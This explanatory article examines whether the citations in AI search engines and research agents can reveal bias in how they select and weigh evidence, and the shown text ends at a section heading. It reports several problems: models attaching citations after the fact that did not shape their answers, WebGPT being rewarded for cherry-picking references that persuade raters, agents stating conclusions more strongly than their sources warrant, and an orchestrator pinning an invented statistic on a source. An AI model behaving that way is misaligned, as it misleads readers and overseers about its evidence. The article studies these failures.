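# Can source attribution reveal bias in how an AI model selects and weighs evidence?

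## How AI systems find, use and cite sources

An AI search engine answers a question in prose instead of returning a page of links. It runs one or more web searches, gives the results to a large language model, and displays the model's text with links, called citations, beside its statements. A deep research agent works the same way but takes many more steps and writes a long report with citations. Source attribution means linking a statement in such an answer or report to the document that should support it.

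Citations let a reader check a statement against its source. It is less clear whether anyone can use them to detect bias in how the system chose and interpreted its sources. This bias is hardest to detect on contested questions, where informed people or credible sources disagree, because an answer can mislead by omission or emphasis even when every sentence in it is true. What a citation can reveal also depends on how the system produced it.

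### From question to cited answer

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI systems that cite sources, describes the basic routine. A retrieval system, often a traditional search engine, fetches documents likely to contain parts of the answer. The AI system then puts the user's question and the documents into one prompt, and the model writes an answer with citations. Current products add decisions at nearly every step, and the model makes many of them.

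In its guide for developers, Google describes its Gemini model as first analysing the prompt to determine whether a search could improve the answer. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, states more explicitly that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when it draws on "stable knowledge" such as established facts or the fundamentals of science. The direct answers come from parametric memory, the information a model has absorbed in training and can state without reading any document. The decision whether to search matters a good deal on contested questions, because the model has to judge what counts as established before it has read anything.

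If the model searches, it writes the queries itself. Google's advice to website owners calls its version "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", which will tend to return pages by different authors. The user's wording matters too. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) acknowledges that asking why an iguana is a good pet may produce a different response from asking why it isn't. Later queries also depend on earlier results. According to AWS's *Web Search*, a model using Amazon's search tool can use its first results to reword the query and search again if it finds them insufficient.

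The next step, retrieval and ranking, is mostly done by a search engine, not the language model. Google uses its core ranking systems to pick pages for its AI answers, and a page must already be in its index and eligible to appear in ordinary results. The evidence pool is all the relevant documents a system could have used for a question, including those the engine leaves out or ranks low. An application's developer can narrow the search further. OpenAI's *Web search* lets developers restrict a search to up to 100 named sites or block up to 100. Its sample request about the diabetes drug semaglutide allows five medical and government sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The citations in the resulting answer would not show that the search had been filtered.

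A search can return pages that the model never reads. OpenAI records searching, opening a page, and searching within a page as separate actions. A setting controls how much text from the results reaches the model. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write and run a small program that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Developers can choose to leave the raw results out of the response they receive, but then they cannot see what the program removed.

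When the model drafts its answer, it can again draw on parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its weights during training. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to ensure that an answer relies only on the retrieved documents. AWS states that when the results do not support an answer, the model tells the user so and does not fill the gap from its training data. That is the intended behaviour, but the finished text does not mark which phrases came from a page and which from training. Memory presumably affects the earlier steps too, since the model uses what it learned in training to word a query or pick out a promising title.

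The citations come last. Each citation in Google's format links part of the answer, identified by the positions of its first and last characters, to a web address. Anthropic also includes up to 150 characters of the cited passage. OpenAI's links in the text show only the most relevant references. Its separate "sources" field gives developers every address the model consulted, which is often a longer list.

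Deep research agents spread these steps over several models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the work and creates subagents, which each search independently and return their findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to search further. After the research has finished, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong.

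### Citations written with the answer and citations added afterwards

Some systems have the model write each citation as it writes the sentence, while others finish the text first and then look for support. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* explains how to set up the first approach. The developer defines the units that the model may cite, presents the material in a clear structure, specifies the exact form of the citation, and tells the model when to use it. Software then extracts the citations and can turn them into links.

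*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Of the approaches that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve them before the model writes and 18% retrieve them afterwards. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents. These are shares of the research literature, not of products on the market, but they show that retrieving sources after writing is an established technique.

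When a system writes an answer before searching for sources, its citations cannot show how the answer was formed, because the model had not read the cited documents when it wrote the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, extend the point to systems that retrieve documents, write an uncited answer from them, and then run a new search for support. The second search starts from the finished text and runs independently of the first, so it may return a page the model never saw. If it returns a page the model relied on, it does so because the contents match, and it would have returned the same page if the model had ignored it. Wallat and colleagues call the citations from both designs "unfaithful to the model by design".

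Anthropic's CitationAgent falls somewhere in between. It works from documents gathered during the research, so a page it cites may well have shaped the report. But it did not write the report, and it can only compare the report's text with the text of each source. Other after-the-fact methods also involve no second search. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes them as tracing a finished answer back to its sources through signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns. The model's internal signals are the right place to look for evidence of which sources shaped the answer, although these methods require extra computation.

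Citations that a model writes along with its answer are more likely to reflect what it used, because the documents were in its context at the time, but Wallat and colleagues stress that this is not guaranteed. Anthropic (2025) makes a stronger claim when it describes its Citations feature as pointing to the exact passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". Read literally, this means that the cited passages influenced the response, and finding a matching passage would not be enough to establish that.

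Adding citations in a second pass can still help readers check facts. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with writing citations alongside the text on four datasets, mostly using one small open model. Two human annotators judged that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% of those with citations written alongside the text. On a fact-checking dataset, however, citations written alongside the text were more often right, though they covered far fewer of the sources they should have. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses. A hospital or law firm that did so might well get links that are better for verifying statements, but they would be useless as a record of how the model arrived at those statements.

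### Selection, weighting, correctness and faithfulness

Four terms keep these matters apart. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a congestion charge has made the air in a Swedish city cleaner.

Selection covers the steps that determine which documents from the evidence pool the system searches for, returns, opens and cites. If an agent searches only in English and so never finds the city's own evaluation in Swedish, its selection has a gap. Weighting is how much each document the model read affects the answer's conclusion and text. If the agent reads one study that found cleaner air and another that found no change, and gives four sentences to the first and half a clause to the second, the imbalance is in its weighting.

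Citation correctness means that the cited document supports the statement attached to it. For example, an answer states that nitrogen dioxide fell by 10%, and the linked page gives the same figure. Citation faithfulness also requires that the document causally affected the statement. In this example, the model must have written 10% because it had read that figure on the linked page.

A citation is correct but not faithful if the document supports the answer but the model did not rely on it. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that contains this sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have generated it from its training and then attached a document that appears to support it, which is called post-rationalization. The reader sees the same words and the same link either way. The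 reader gets a hint of what happened only if the model cites an unsuitable page, such as one about Berlin's nightlife, because the word "Berlin" occurs there.

### Three meanings of bias

People who call an AI answer biased may mean that its conclusion leans to one side, that the sources it cites do, or that the answer departs from a stated standard of evidence, such as reflecting the balance of the sound studies on a question.

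These can occur separately. An answer saying that vaccines do not cause autism is completely one-sided, and its sources probably will be too, yet it meets the standard just mentioned. An answer that gave five links to each side of that question would fail the standard badly, despite its perfectly even source list. Google warns of problems in both directions with AI Mode, its conversational search feature. If the vast majority of web content on a topic takes one view, the response may reflect that imbalance. And because the feature is meant to be objective and comprehensive, it may occasionally treat unlike things as equivalent.

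A reader with some way to classify statements and sources can look for the first two kinds of slant in the answer itself. Identifying the third requires a standard, and people disagree about which standard to use for political sources. The standard used here also requires knowing what is in the evidence pool, which the answer does not show.

### Twenty studies, four citations

In an invented case, 10 of 20 equally good studies favour a policy and 10 do not. The agent's search returns 7 that favour it and 3 that do not. The agent opens 4 of the 7 and 1 of the 3, then cites 3 that favour the policy and 1 that does not. Of the 10 sentences in its answer, 8 favour the policy, although every citation is correct.

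In a second scenario, the literature itself leans, with 15 studies in favour and 5 not. The agent keeps to that 3-to-1 ratio in both its searching and its reading, and it cites the same four studies in the same ten sentences as in the first scenario.

| Stage | Even literature (favour / do not) | Leaning literature (favour / do not) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that exist | 10 / 10 | 15 / 5 |
| Search returns | 7 / 3 | 9 / 3 |
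| Agent opens | 4 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Agent cites | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Sentences in the answer | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 |

A reader sees only the last two rows, and they are identical. If bias means failing to reflect the sound studies, the first answer is far off and the second is as close as ten sentences allow (7.5 would be exact). The answers do not differ in the other two senses of bias. Clicking on the links would not reveal the difference, because each leads to a good study that supports the sentence beside it. The first answer's two remaining sentences could also be enough for it to pass a simple test for one-sidedness, since Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count an answer to a debate question as one-sided only if it has no statements for or no statements against.

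If the agent drew its four citations at random, a 3-to-1 list would be some evidence of a 3-to-1 literature. An evenly split literature would produce a 3-to-1 list in favour about 25% of the time and the leaning literature about 47% of the time, so the list would favour a leaning literature by a little less than two to one. But an agent does not choose its citations at random. Its queries, the search engine's ranking and its own choice of pages may all be skewed in ways the reader does not know, and skews of the right size would make the list equally likely with either literature.

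The source list also doesn't show where the slant arose. In the first world, the odds in favour of the policy start at 1 to 1 and reach 4 to 1 in the final text. The search multiplies them by about 2.3 and the choice of pages to open by about 1.7. Citing multiplies them by 0.75, because the agent leaves out one favourable study it had read, so the source list is somewhat more balanced than the reading behind it. The writing then multiplies them by 1.33. The search has the largest effect, but that effect combines the model's wording with the engine's ranking, and the four links don't show how much each contributed.

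Seeing everything that the search returned, as developers can with OpenAI's "sources" field, would not be enough for the reader to tell the two worlds apart. In the first world, 7 of the 10 returned studies favour the policy (70%), and in the second, 9 of 12 do (75%). The reader would also need the studies that the search did not return. In the first world there are ten of these, and seven of them do not favour the policy.

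## Four views on what citations can reveal

The same set of links can accompany a fair answer or a slanted one, and people who build and study these systems disagree about how much that matters. Some value the links anyway because anyone can follow them. Others worry that links make a slanted answer more convincing. Auditors tend to treat links as raw data that mean little without a comparison. Still others doubt that an uneven list of sources is a fault at all. Most writers hold more than one of these views, and some of the best objections to each view come from its own supporters.

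### Accountability: any reader can check

The case for citations grew out of a practical problem in training. People had to grade long answers for accuracy, which is hard without expertise in the subject. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI therefore trained versions of GPT-3, in *WebGPT*, to collect evidence through a text-only web browser, where the model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. Each quotation became a reference, stored with the page's title and site, and the model then wrote its answer from the question and these references. Raters could judge the answer against the references without "a difficult and subjective process of independent research".

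Nakano and colleagues argue that citing sources makes raters' judgements more accurate and more consistent. Two raters may disagree about whether a technical or vague claim is true. It is much easier to judge whether a given passage supports the claim, and to write instructions that both raters will apply in the same way. Users can also follow up the sources themselves. The developers could inspect everything WebGPT did while browsing, which most readers of a cited answer cannot do today.

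A few months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at the AI lab DeepMind made checking even quicker. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* describes GopherCite, a model that placed a quotation beside its answer, so readers no longer had to search the web page for the relevant line. The researchers constrained the model's output so that the quotation had to match the page word for word. In two filtered test sets, raters found the answers both plausible and supported for 80% of the factual questions and 67% of the requests for explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest.

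GopherCite's design also shows that a good quotation guarantees little. The model based each draft on a single web page, writing the answer before the quotation. A scoring model trained on raters' preferences then picked the draft to show. On a contested question, a user would see one page's account, accurately quoted, and nothing from the pages used for the rejected drafts. Menick and colleagues write that their method "makes no attempt to guarantee" that the quotation reflects the model's reason for making the claim. They also warn that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

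In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google turned the idea into a general standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. When a system supplies a sentence *s* with a passage *P*, the sentence meets the standard if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, with the statement "According to *P*, *s*". Annotators first decide whether they can understand the sentence in its context, then apply the test to its full meaning. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the reply, although it never mentions his age.

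This standard, published in a journal in 2023, is essentially a test of citation correctness. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source and the truth of the sentence to other measures. A sentence saying that the Earth is flat would pass if the system cited a pamphlet that says so.

Deep research agents have made the accountability argument more ambitious. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent can write a report in minutes, while a careful reader may need hours to trace its claims. They call an agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. Reviewers would have the report, the cited sources and a graph that links source passages to intermediate inferences, and those inferences to the final claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports"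 or "contradicts".

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that a reviewer can trace all the way back to sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

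Rasheed and colleagues reject the objection that ordinary logs provide enough of a trail, arguing that a log lists an agent's actions but not how the evidence supports each claim. They point to The AI Scientist, an automated research system that reported improved training efficiency when both accuracy and the amount of computation had risen. Its evaluators had to work through code and logs for hours to reconstruct what had happened. Rasheed and colleagues also reject the objection that better models will make records of how evidence supports claims unnecessary, arguing that users need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is right.

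Rasheed and colleagues concede that "today's logs and citation practices are structurally insufficient", so they are arguing mainly for systems that developers have yet to build. Their measures can also miss biased selection, because contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved. In the evenly split literature of twenty studies described earlier, the search returned seven studies that favour the policy and three that do not, which makes 21 conflicting pairs. An agent that reported all 21 would get a perfect score, even though it had missed seven of the ten unfavourable studies.

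### Concealment: citations can look like proof

Nelson Liu, then a graduate student at Stanford, tested four AI search engines with Zhang and Liang for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). They found that about a quarter of the citations did not support the statements they accompanied. "Their statements have a facade of trustworthiness," Liu said of the search engines in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article on the study. Liu was also troubled that the answers people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations, possibly because systems that copied closely from web pages cited them well but produced clumsier text. Readers who took fluency as a sign of quality would have trusted the answers with less accurate citations. The pattern may not hold for current products.

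Liu worried about citations that don't support the answer, but Wallat and colleagues argue that readers can misplace their trust even when the citation does support it. They treat a citation as a kind of explanation a model gives for its answer, since to attribute something is to indicate its cause. A citation can be correct but unfaithful, meaning that the page supports the answer but the model didn't work from it. A reader who checks such a citation will trust the answer more, wrongly assuming that the model used the page. Wallat and colleagues found signs of this post-rationalization in the one model they tested. They think it matters most in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a simple fact check may not be enough.

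The argument is strongest for answers that mislead by omission. In the twenty-study example, a reader who checks all four links will reasonably become more confident in the answer, whether it came from the even literature or the leaning one. Checking therefore makes the slanted answer more persuasive. This is a form of citation-washing, which means using citations, with or without intent to deceive, to give an answer more credibility than its evidence, or its use of that evidence, justifies.

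Nakano and colleagues warned that their training procedure encouraged a model to cherry-pick references that would persuade the raters, even if these didn't fairly represent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions built into a question, and they expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. As a remedy, they suggested debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

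Studies of users give this worry some support. Participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, trusted citations on factual matters regardless of the site they led to. They came from an academic environment, where people learn to expect accurate citations. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier work in which the mere presence of sources made people more confident, while checking the sources helped them judge when to rely on the answer. The benefit of checking supports the case for accountability, although checking did not eliminate over-reliance.

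### Audit: citations are data that need a comparison

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that a report can mislead even when its citations are correct, but they treat this as a measurement problem. What an agent finds early affects its later queries, which documents it opens and when it stops. The documents it reads are therefore a selective sample, and nobody can judge that sample without knowing what it was drawn from. Xiao and colleagues fix a "candidate pool" of documents in advance and score each one from −1 to 1 by the direction and strength of its evidence. They can then compare the pool's average score with that of the documents the agent opened.

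This comparison separates the two worlds. If each study that favours the policy scores 1 and each of the others scores −1, the even literature averages 0, but the four favourable studies and one unfavourable study that the agent opened there average 0.6. The leaning literature averages 0.5, and so do the three favourable studies and one unfavourable study that the agent opened there. So the search was skewed only in the world with the even literature. The source list could not show this difference because the four cited studies average 0.5 in both worlds.

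Xiao and colleagues tested how far a search can drift by running two open models on 200 questions from a benchmark of medical systematic reviews. They kept the studies for each question fixed and ranked either the supporting or the opposing ones first. This changed the average score of the studies the models read by about 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1. The models were fairly small, and a stronger agent might be less sensitive to the order of its results, but a reader couldn't tell from the final citations whether it was.

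A gap between the pool and the documents read still does not show what caused it. To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues rerun the same search but replace the agent's choice of documents with a random choice, its decision about when to stop with a fixed number of rounds, or both. They also prove that correcting a skewed sample and explaining it are separate tasks. A method that reliably recovers the pool's average must give the same result, on average, for any way of searching it can handle, so comparing its results for two ways of searching will not reveal whether one led the agent to read far more favourable evidence.

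Other researchers experiment on different parts of the process. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses 1,000 miniature collections of 19 to 29 documents, each with a known correct answer. The experimenters keep the question and documents fixed, vary the order of results, the agent's apparent work so far or its initial hypothesis, and log every query and every document the agent sees or opens. *CITECHOICE* (2026) tests how the presentation of documents affects which ones a model cites, without telling the model that it is comparing them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) attaches different publishers' names to equivalent text. These experiments can isolate causes that a list of sources would not reveal, but they are somewhat less realistic. For example, half the documents in the miniature collections are no longer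 than about 18 words.

Nobody has the whole pool of evidence on the open web, so auditors have to compare a system's citations with some other baseline. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems. Social media supplied 0.1% of the citations from an OpenAI model with web search, 8.5% of those in Google's AI Overviews and 13.4% of ordinary Google results. Citation data on this scale can show that systems draw on very different sources, but not which system is skewed, because Google's ordinary results are themselves a selection. Huang and colleagues call the differences "source-selection biases", a description that depends on a view of what the right mix would be.

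### Reliability: an uneven list may be the right one

Sources differ in how carefully they check facts, and a system that ignored this would give worse answers. Nakano and colleagues designed WebGPT to favor reliable sources by asking for trustworthy references in their instructions and relying on the filtering in Microsoft's Bing search engine. They believe this preference is why WebGPT repeated fewer common misconceptions than GPT-3 did, so its uneven source lists were probably an improvement.

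*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examines a contested referendum in Iceland, a harder case for the view that answers should mirror the available sources. Trustworthy material in Icelandic was scarce on many questions, and campaigners could flood the web with articles that an AI assistant would find and cite. An assistant that represented the available pages in proportion would reward whoever had published the most. The study therefore argues for treating the trustworthiness of sources as part of the quality of information, alongside accuracy and currency.

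Khan and colleagues provide some experimental support for this position. They describe the tested models' preferences as largely rational and sensitive to context, but with deviations they could not explain, such as some models favouring news sources with fewer followers.

Whether a difference in citations counts as bias depends on the standard used to judge it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compares the sites cited in Google's AI summaries with those on the first page of results for the same queries. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.732 and the first-page sites 0.611. An auditor who used the first page as the baseline would report a skew toward more credible sites, while someone who thinks credible sites deserve more weight would consider the summaries an improvement on the ordinary results. The averages cover only sites that have a credibility score,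 and a site with a high score can still have unreliable pages.

Wikipedia has long had separate policies on whether text is supported by sources and whether it is balanced. The verifiability policy requires that readers be able to trace all material to reliable, published sources, and it places the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores the material. But under the same policy, "Verifiability does not guarantee inclusion". Well-cited text must also meet a neutrality policy, under which articles represent majority and significant minority views "in rough proportion to the prominence of each view". Editors may leave out the views of tiny minorities, and individual sources need not be neutral. An article may therefore comply with both policies with twelve citations for one view and one for another, whereas six for each may give a marginal view too much space.

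A reader can check verifiability one citation at a time, but judging whether a view has received due weight requires knowing the whole literature and which parts of it are reliable. Wikipedia's editors argue about these judgements on public discussion pages. AI search engines make similar judgements in their ranking systems and models, where users can't see or dispute them.

Defenders of the reliability argument could explain any uneven list of sources as the result of better judgement, and then no list would count as evidence against a system. To avoid this, they have to say in advance which sources deserve more weight, and why.

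### Where the views are compatible

Despite this warning, Liu still supports citations. Stanford HAI quotes Liu as calling a source for every statement "the bare minimum" for building trust. Liu also admits to trusting Wikipedia while almost never checking its sources. These positions can be reconciled, because a Wikipedia article has many readers, and when one of them corrects an error, everyone who comes later sees the correction. An AI search engine may write a new answer for each user, so there may be nobody else to check it, and a correction may help only the person who made it. Links help correct errors for other users only if somebody collects the corrections and acts on them.

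Accountability and auditing require much of the same information. The graphs Rasheed and colleagues propose would give auditors much of their data if they also included the documents the agent found but did not use. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* recommends that public services log and audit the sources they cite, and show users where information comes from. A service could do all of this with one set of records.

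Auditing is also compatible with favouring reliable sources. Xiao and colleagues weight every document equally, but they call this a convention of their benchmark and allow an auditor to set weights for quality beforehand. Suppose the ten favourable studies in the even literature are better than the others and each deserves three times the weight. The pool's average then rises from 0 to 0.5, which equals the balance of the four cited studies, so the list that looked skewed now meets the standard. The auditor has to choose the weights before seeing the list, because weights chosen afterwards could justify almost any result.

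### What would decide between them

Most of the remaining disagreements are factual. If citations are nearly always correct, and enough people follow them to catch the errors, the accountability view is right about how these systems work in practice. If errors are common, or readers gain confidence from links they never open, the evidence favours the concealment view.

A correct link doesn't show whether the cited page shaped the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the relevant facts on the page and asking the question again. If the model changes its statement or looks for other support, the citation was probably a fair record of what it used, which the accountability view requires. If it repeats the old statement and still cites the altered page, Wallat and colleagues are right to warn of misplaced trust.

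It also matters how well a list of sources predicts the pool it was drawn from. If the two match closely across many contested questions, readers could learn a good deal from the list alone, and elaborate audits would add little. The audit view is stronger if similar lists often come from very different pools, as they did with the twenty studies.

Researchers can test a model's preference for certain publishers by changing the publisher's name and keeping the content the same. If the preference matches publishers' records of accuracy on the subject, and the model drops it when the content is plainly poor, that would support the reliability view. If the model favors a famous name over better evidence, the preference is a bias. That would also support the concealment view, because the reader sees only a list of respected publishers.

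Experiments cannot settle what mix of sources an answer should reflect. If every relevant study should count equally, then any departure from the pool's mix of sources is bias, and an audit with equal weights can measure it. People who hold the reliability view think better sources should count for more, and they have to defend a particular set of weights to people who trust other sources.

People may also disagree about what users are entitled to. If they are entitled only to the means to check an answer, accurate links and a usable record are enough, and the accountability view holds. If they are entitled to an answer that won't mislead them even when they don't check it, and many don't, the concealment view holds.

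## Whether cited pages support the text, and whether readers check

The case for accountability depends on citations being correct and readers checking them. When Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four AI search engines in 2023, citations fully supported only about half of the statements. Researchers have since tested much newer systems, including agents that write long reports. The links in these reports usually work and lead to a page on the right subject, but the page is much less certain to contain the specific claim. The measured rates of support depend a good deal on how researchers count.

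### How DeepTRACE scores an answer

For the DeepTRACE audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine AI search engines and research agents 303 questions, with results as of August 2025. The questions included 168 debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that presents arguments on disputed issues. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135.

A language model splits each answer into statements and marks the ones that help answer the question. The audit then builds two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the system listed. In the citation matrix, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't. In the factual-support matrix, a cell is 1 if the source's text supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A language model also fills in the factual-support matrix, making about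 80,000 judgements, one for each pair of statement and source.

Comparing the tables gives two measures:

- Citation accuracy = (cells with a 1 in both tables) ÷ (cells with a 1 in the citation matrix)
- Citation thoroughness = (cells with a 1 in both tables) ÷ (cells with a 1 in the factual-support matrix)

In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven statements and five sources. Four of its seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A relevant statement counts as unsupported only if its row in the factual-support matrix is empty. This rule is lenient because a statement with the wrong citation still passes if another listed source supports it.

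For debate questions, the model also labels each statement as for, against or neutral towards the position implied in the question, and an answer with none for or none against counts as one-sided. The five research agents scored as follows:

| Research agent | One-sided debate answers | Unsupported statements | Listed sources never cited | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 79.1% |
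| YouChat | 63.1% | 74.6% | 66.3% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 32.6% | 62.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 14.5% | 50.3% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%, which is why its summary puts the range across systems at 40% to 80%.

GPT-5 Deep Research had by far the best citations, but more than half of its debate answers left out one side entirely. In one debate, it gave one-sided answers to both versions of the question, each time following the question's slant. Good citations therefore don't guarantee balance, even when a single opposing sentence is enough to count as balanced. However, the wording of the questions encourages one-sided answers. One asks, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an agent that replies only with reasons has arguably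 done what the user asked.

The figures on support depend on the language model that fills in the second table. When two people judged 100 of the same pairs, their labels correlated with the model's at 0.62. If half of those pairs were truly supported and the model erred equally in both directions, it would have agreed with the annotators on about 81% of them. At that error rate, a system with flawless citations would score about 81% for accuracy, roughly what GPT-5 Deep Research scored.

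The model probably missed real support more often than it found false support, so the rates of unsupported statements are more likely too high than too low. YouChat's agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer. If the model had wrongly marked just 2% of statement-source pairs as supported, about two-thirds of the agent's unsupported statements would have appeared to have a supporting source by chance. The audit still counted three-quarters of the agent's statements as unsupported, so false support must have been rare.

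Perplexity's 97.5% figure needs particular caution. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements, of which the audit classed about seven as relevant. At the 97.5% rate, fewer than one of those seven had any support. But the answers also averaged about six citations, 58% of which were accurate. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to accompany statements the audit classed as irrelevant, which are supposed to be mostly introductions and closing remarks.

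### Newer models and longer searches

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked separately whether a cited link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the specific facts. They gave 14 models the same kind of research task and used language models to judge relevance and factual support. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page. The share that passed the factual check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, below the 59% for GPT-5.2.

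A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will therefore usually be reassured, often wrongly. The factual check is strict, though. The software applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge also marks uncertain cases as failures.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls (individual actions such as a search) two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which the model mixes up facts from many pages. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and a longer report with more sentences per link would also score worse under the rule for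 uncited sentences. Whatever the cause, citations became less dependable when the models could do the deep searches people want from research agents.

### Where a research agent loses its citations

Citations can get lost as agents pass material to one another. In many research systems, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They took faulty sentences from the reports of three open-source systems and worked backwards, comparing each sentence with the material the agent had received. If the agent had passed on the information and its citations properly, they moved back to the agent that had supplied that material, and continued until they found where the error began.

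They distinguish four errors. An agent may write something its material does not support, rely on material that had no citation, drop the citation, or keep only some of the citations the sentence needs. Only the first is a hallucination. In the other three, the agent's material supported the sentence, but readers can't find all of that support through the report's citations.

Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, compared with 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors that reached the report began with the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were lost or incomplete citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of internal notes instead of the source documents. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, had a worse problem. Its orchestrator repeatedly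 attached an invented but precise statistic to a source that did not contain it.

AI-Q's results also depend heavily on the measure used. On a larger set of 50 questions, 87.6% of its citations were sound, but only 64.5% of the sentences that needed support had it from their citations. A developer could truthfully advertise the first number, but the second is closer to what a reader would find when trying to verify the whole report. Hirsch and colleagues raised the second number to about 70% just by telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Their automated method matched human verdicts on 76% of the sentences they checked, so these percentages are approximate.

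Chat assistants also omit some citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, among claims with identifiable support, most are supported by a cited page, but a "non-trivial fraction" are supported only by search results that the answer doesn't cite.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Checking sentences against links works best for simple facts. A report's main conclusions usually draw on several sources, and one may support a conclusion that the others would qualify. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines smoothing as stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the cited documents warrant. One report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than an approach built around Stable Diffusion, a well-known image model. In a paper the report cited,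 a token-based model did win in human evaluations, but it scored lower than a Stable Diffusion model on a standard test.

To measure smoothing, they extract a report's main conclusions and run two searches through all the documents it cites, one for evidence that supports each conclusion and one for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A language model groups the evidence by topic and scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the wording is materially misleading.

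Across four sets of research questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models reached that level, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's decisions to flag a conclusion at that level, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps between systems.

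The problem arises partly because the agents read little of what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 requested the full page for only 2%. For the rest, Luna worked from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily include a study's headline result without its limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their wording to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone had much less effect.

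On contested questions, citing a page selectively matters more than getting a date or figure wrong. The linked page may contain evidence for the conclusion, and a reader who finds it may stop there, even though the next paragraph would have weakened the case.

### The forms of citation-washing

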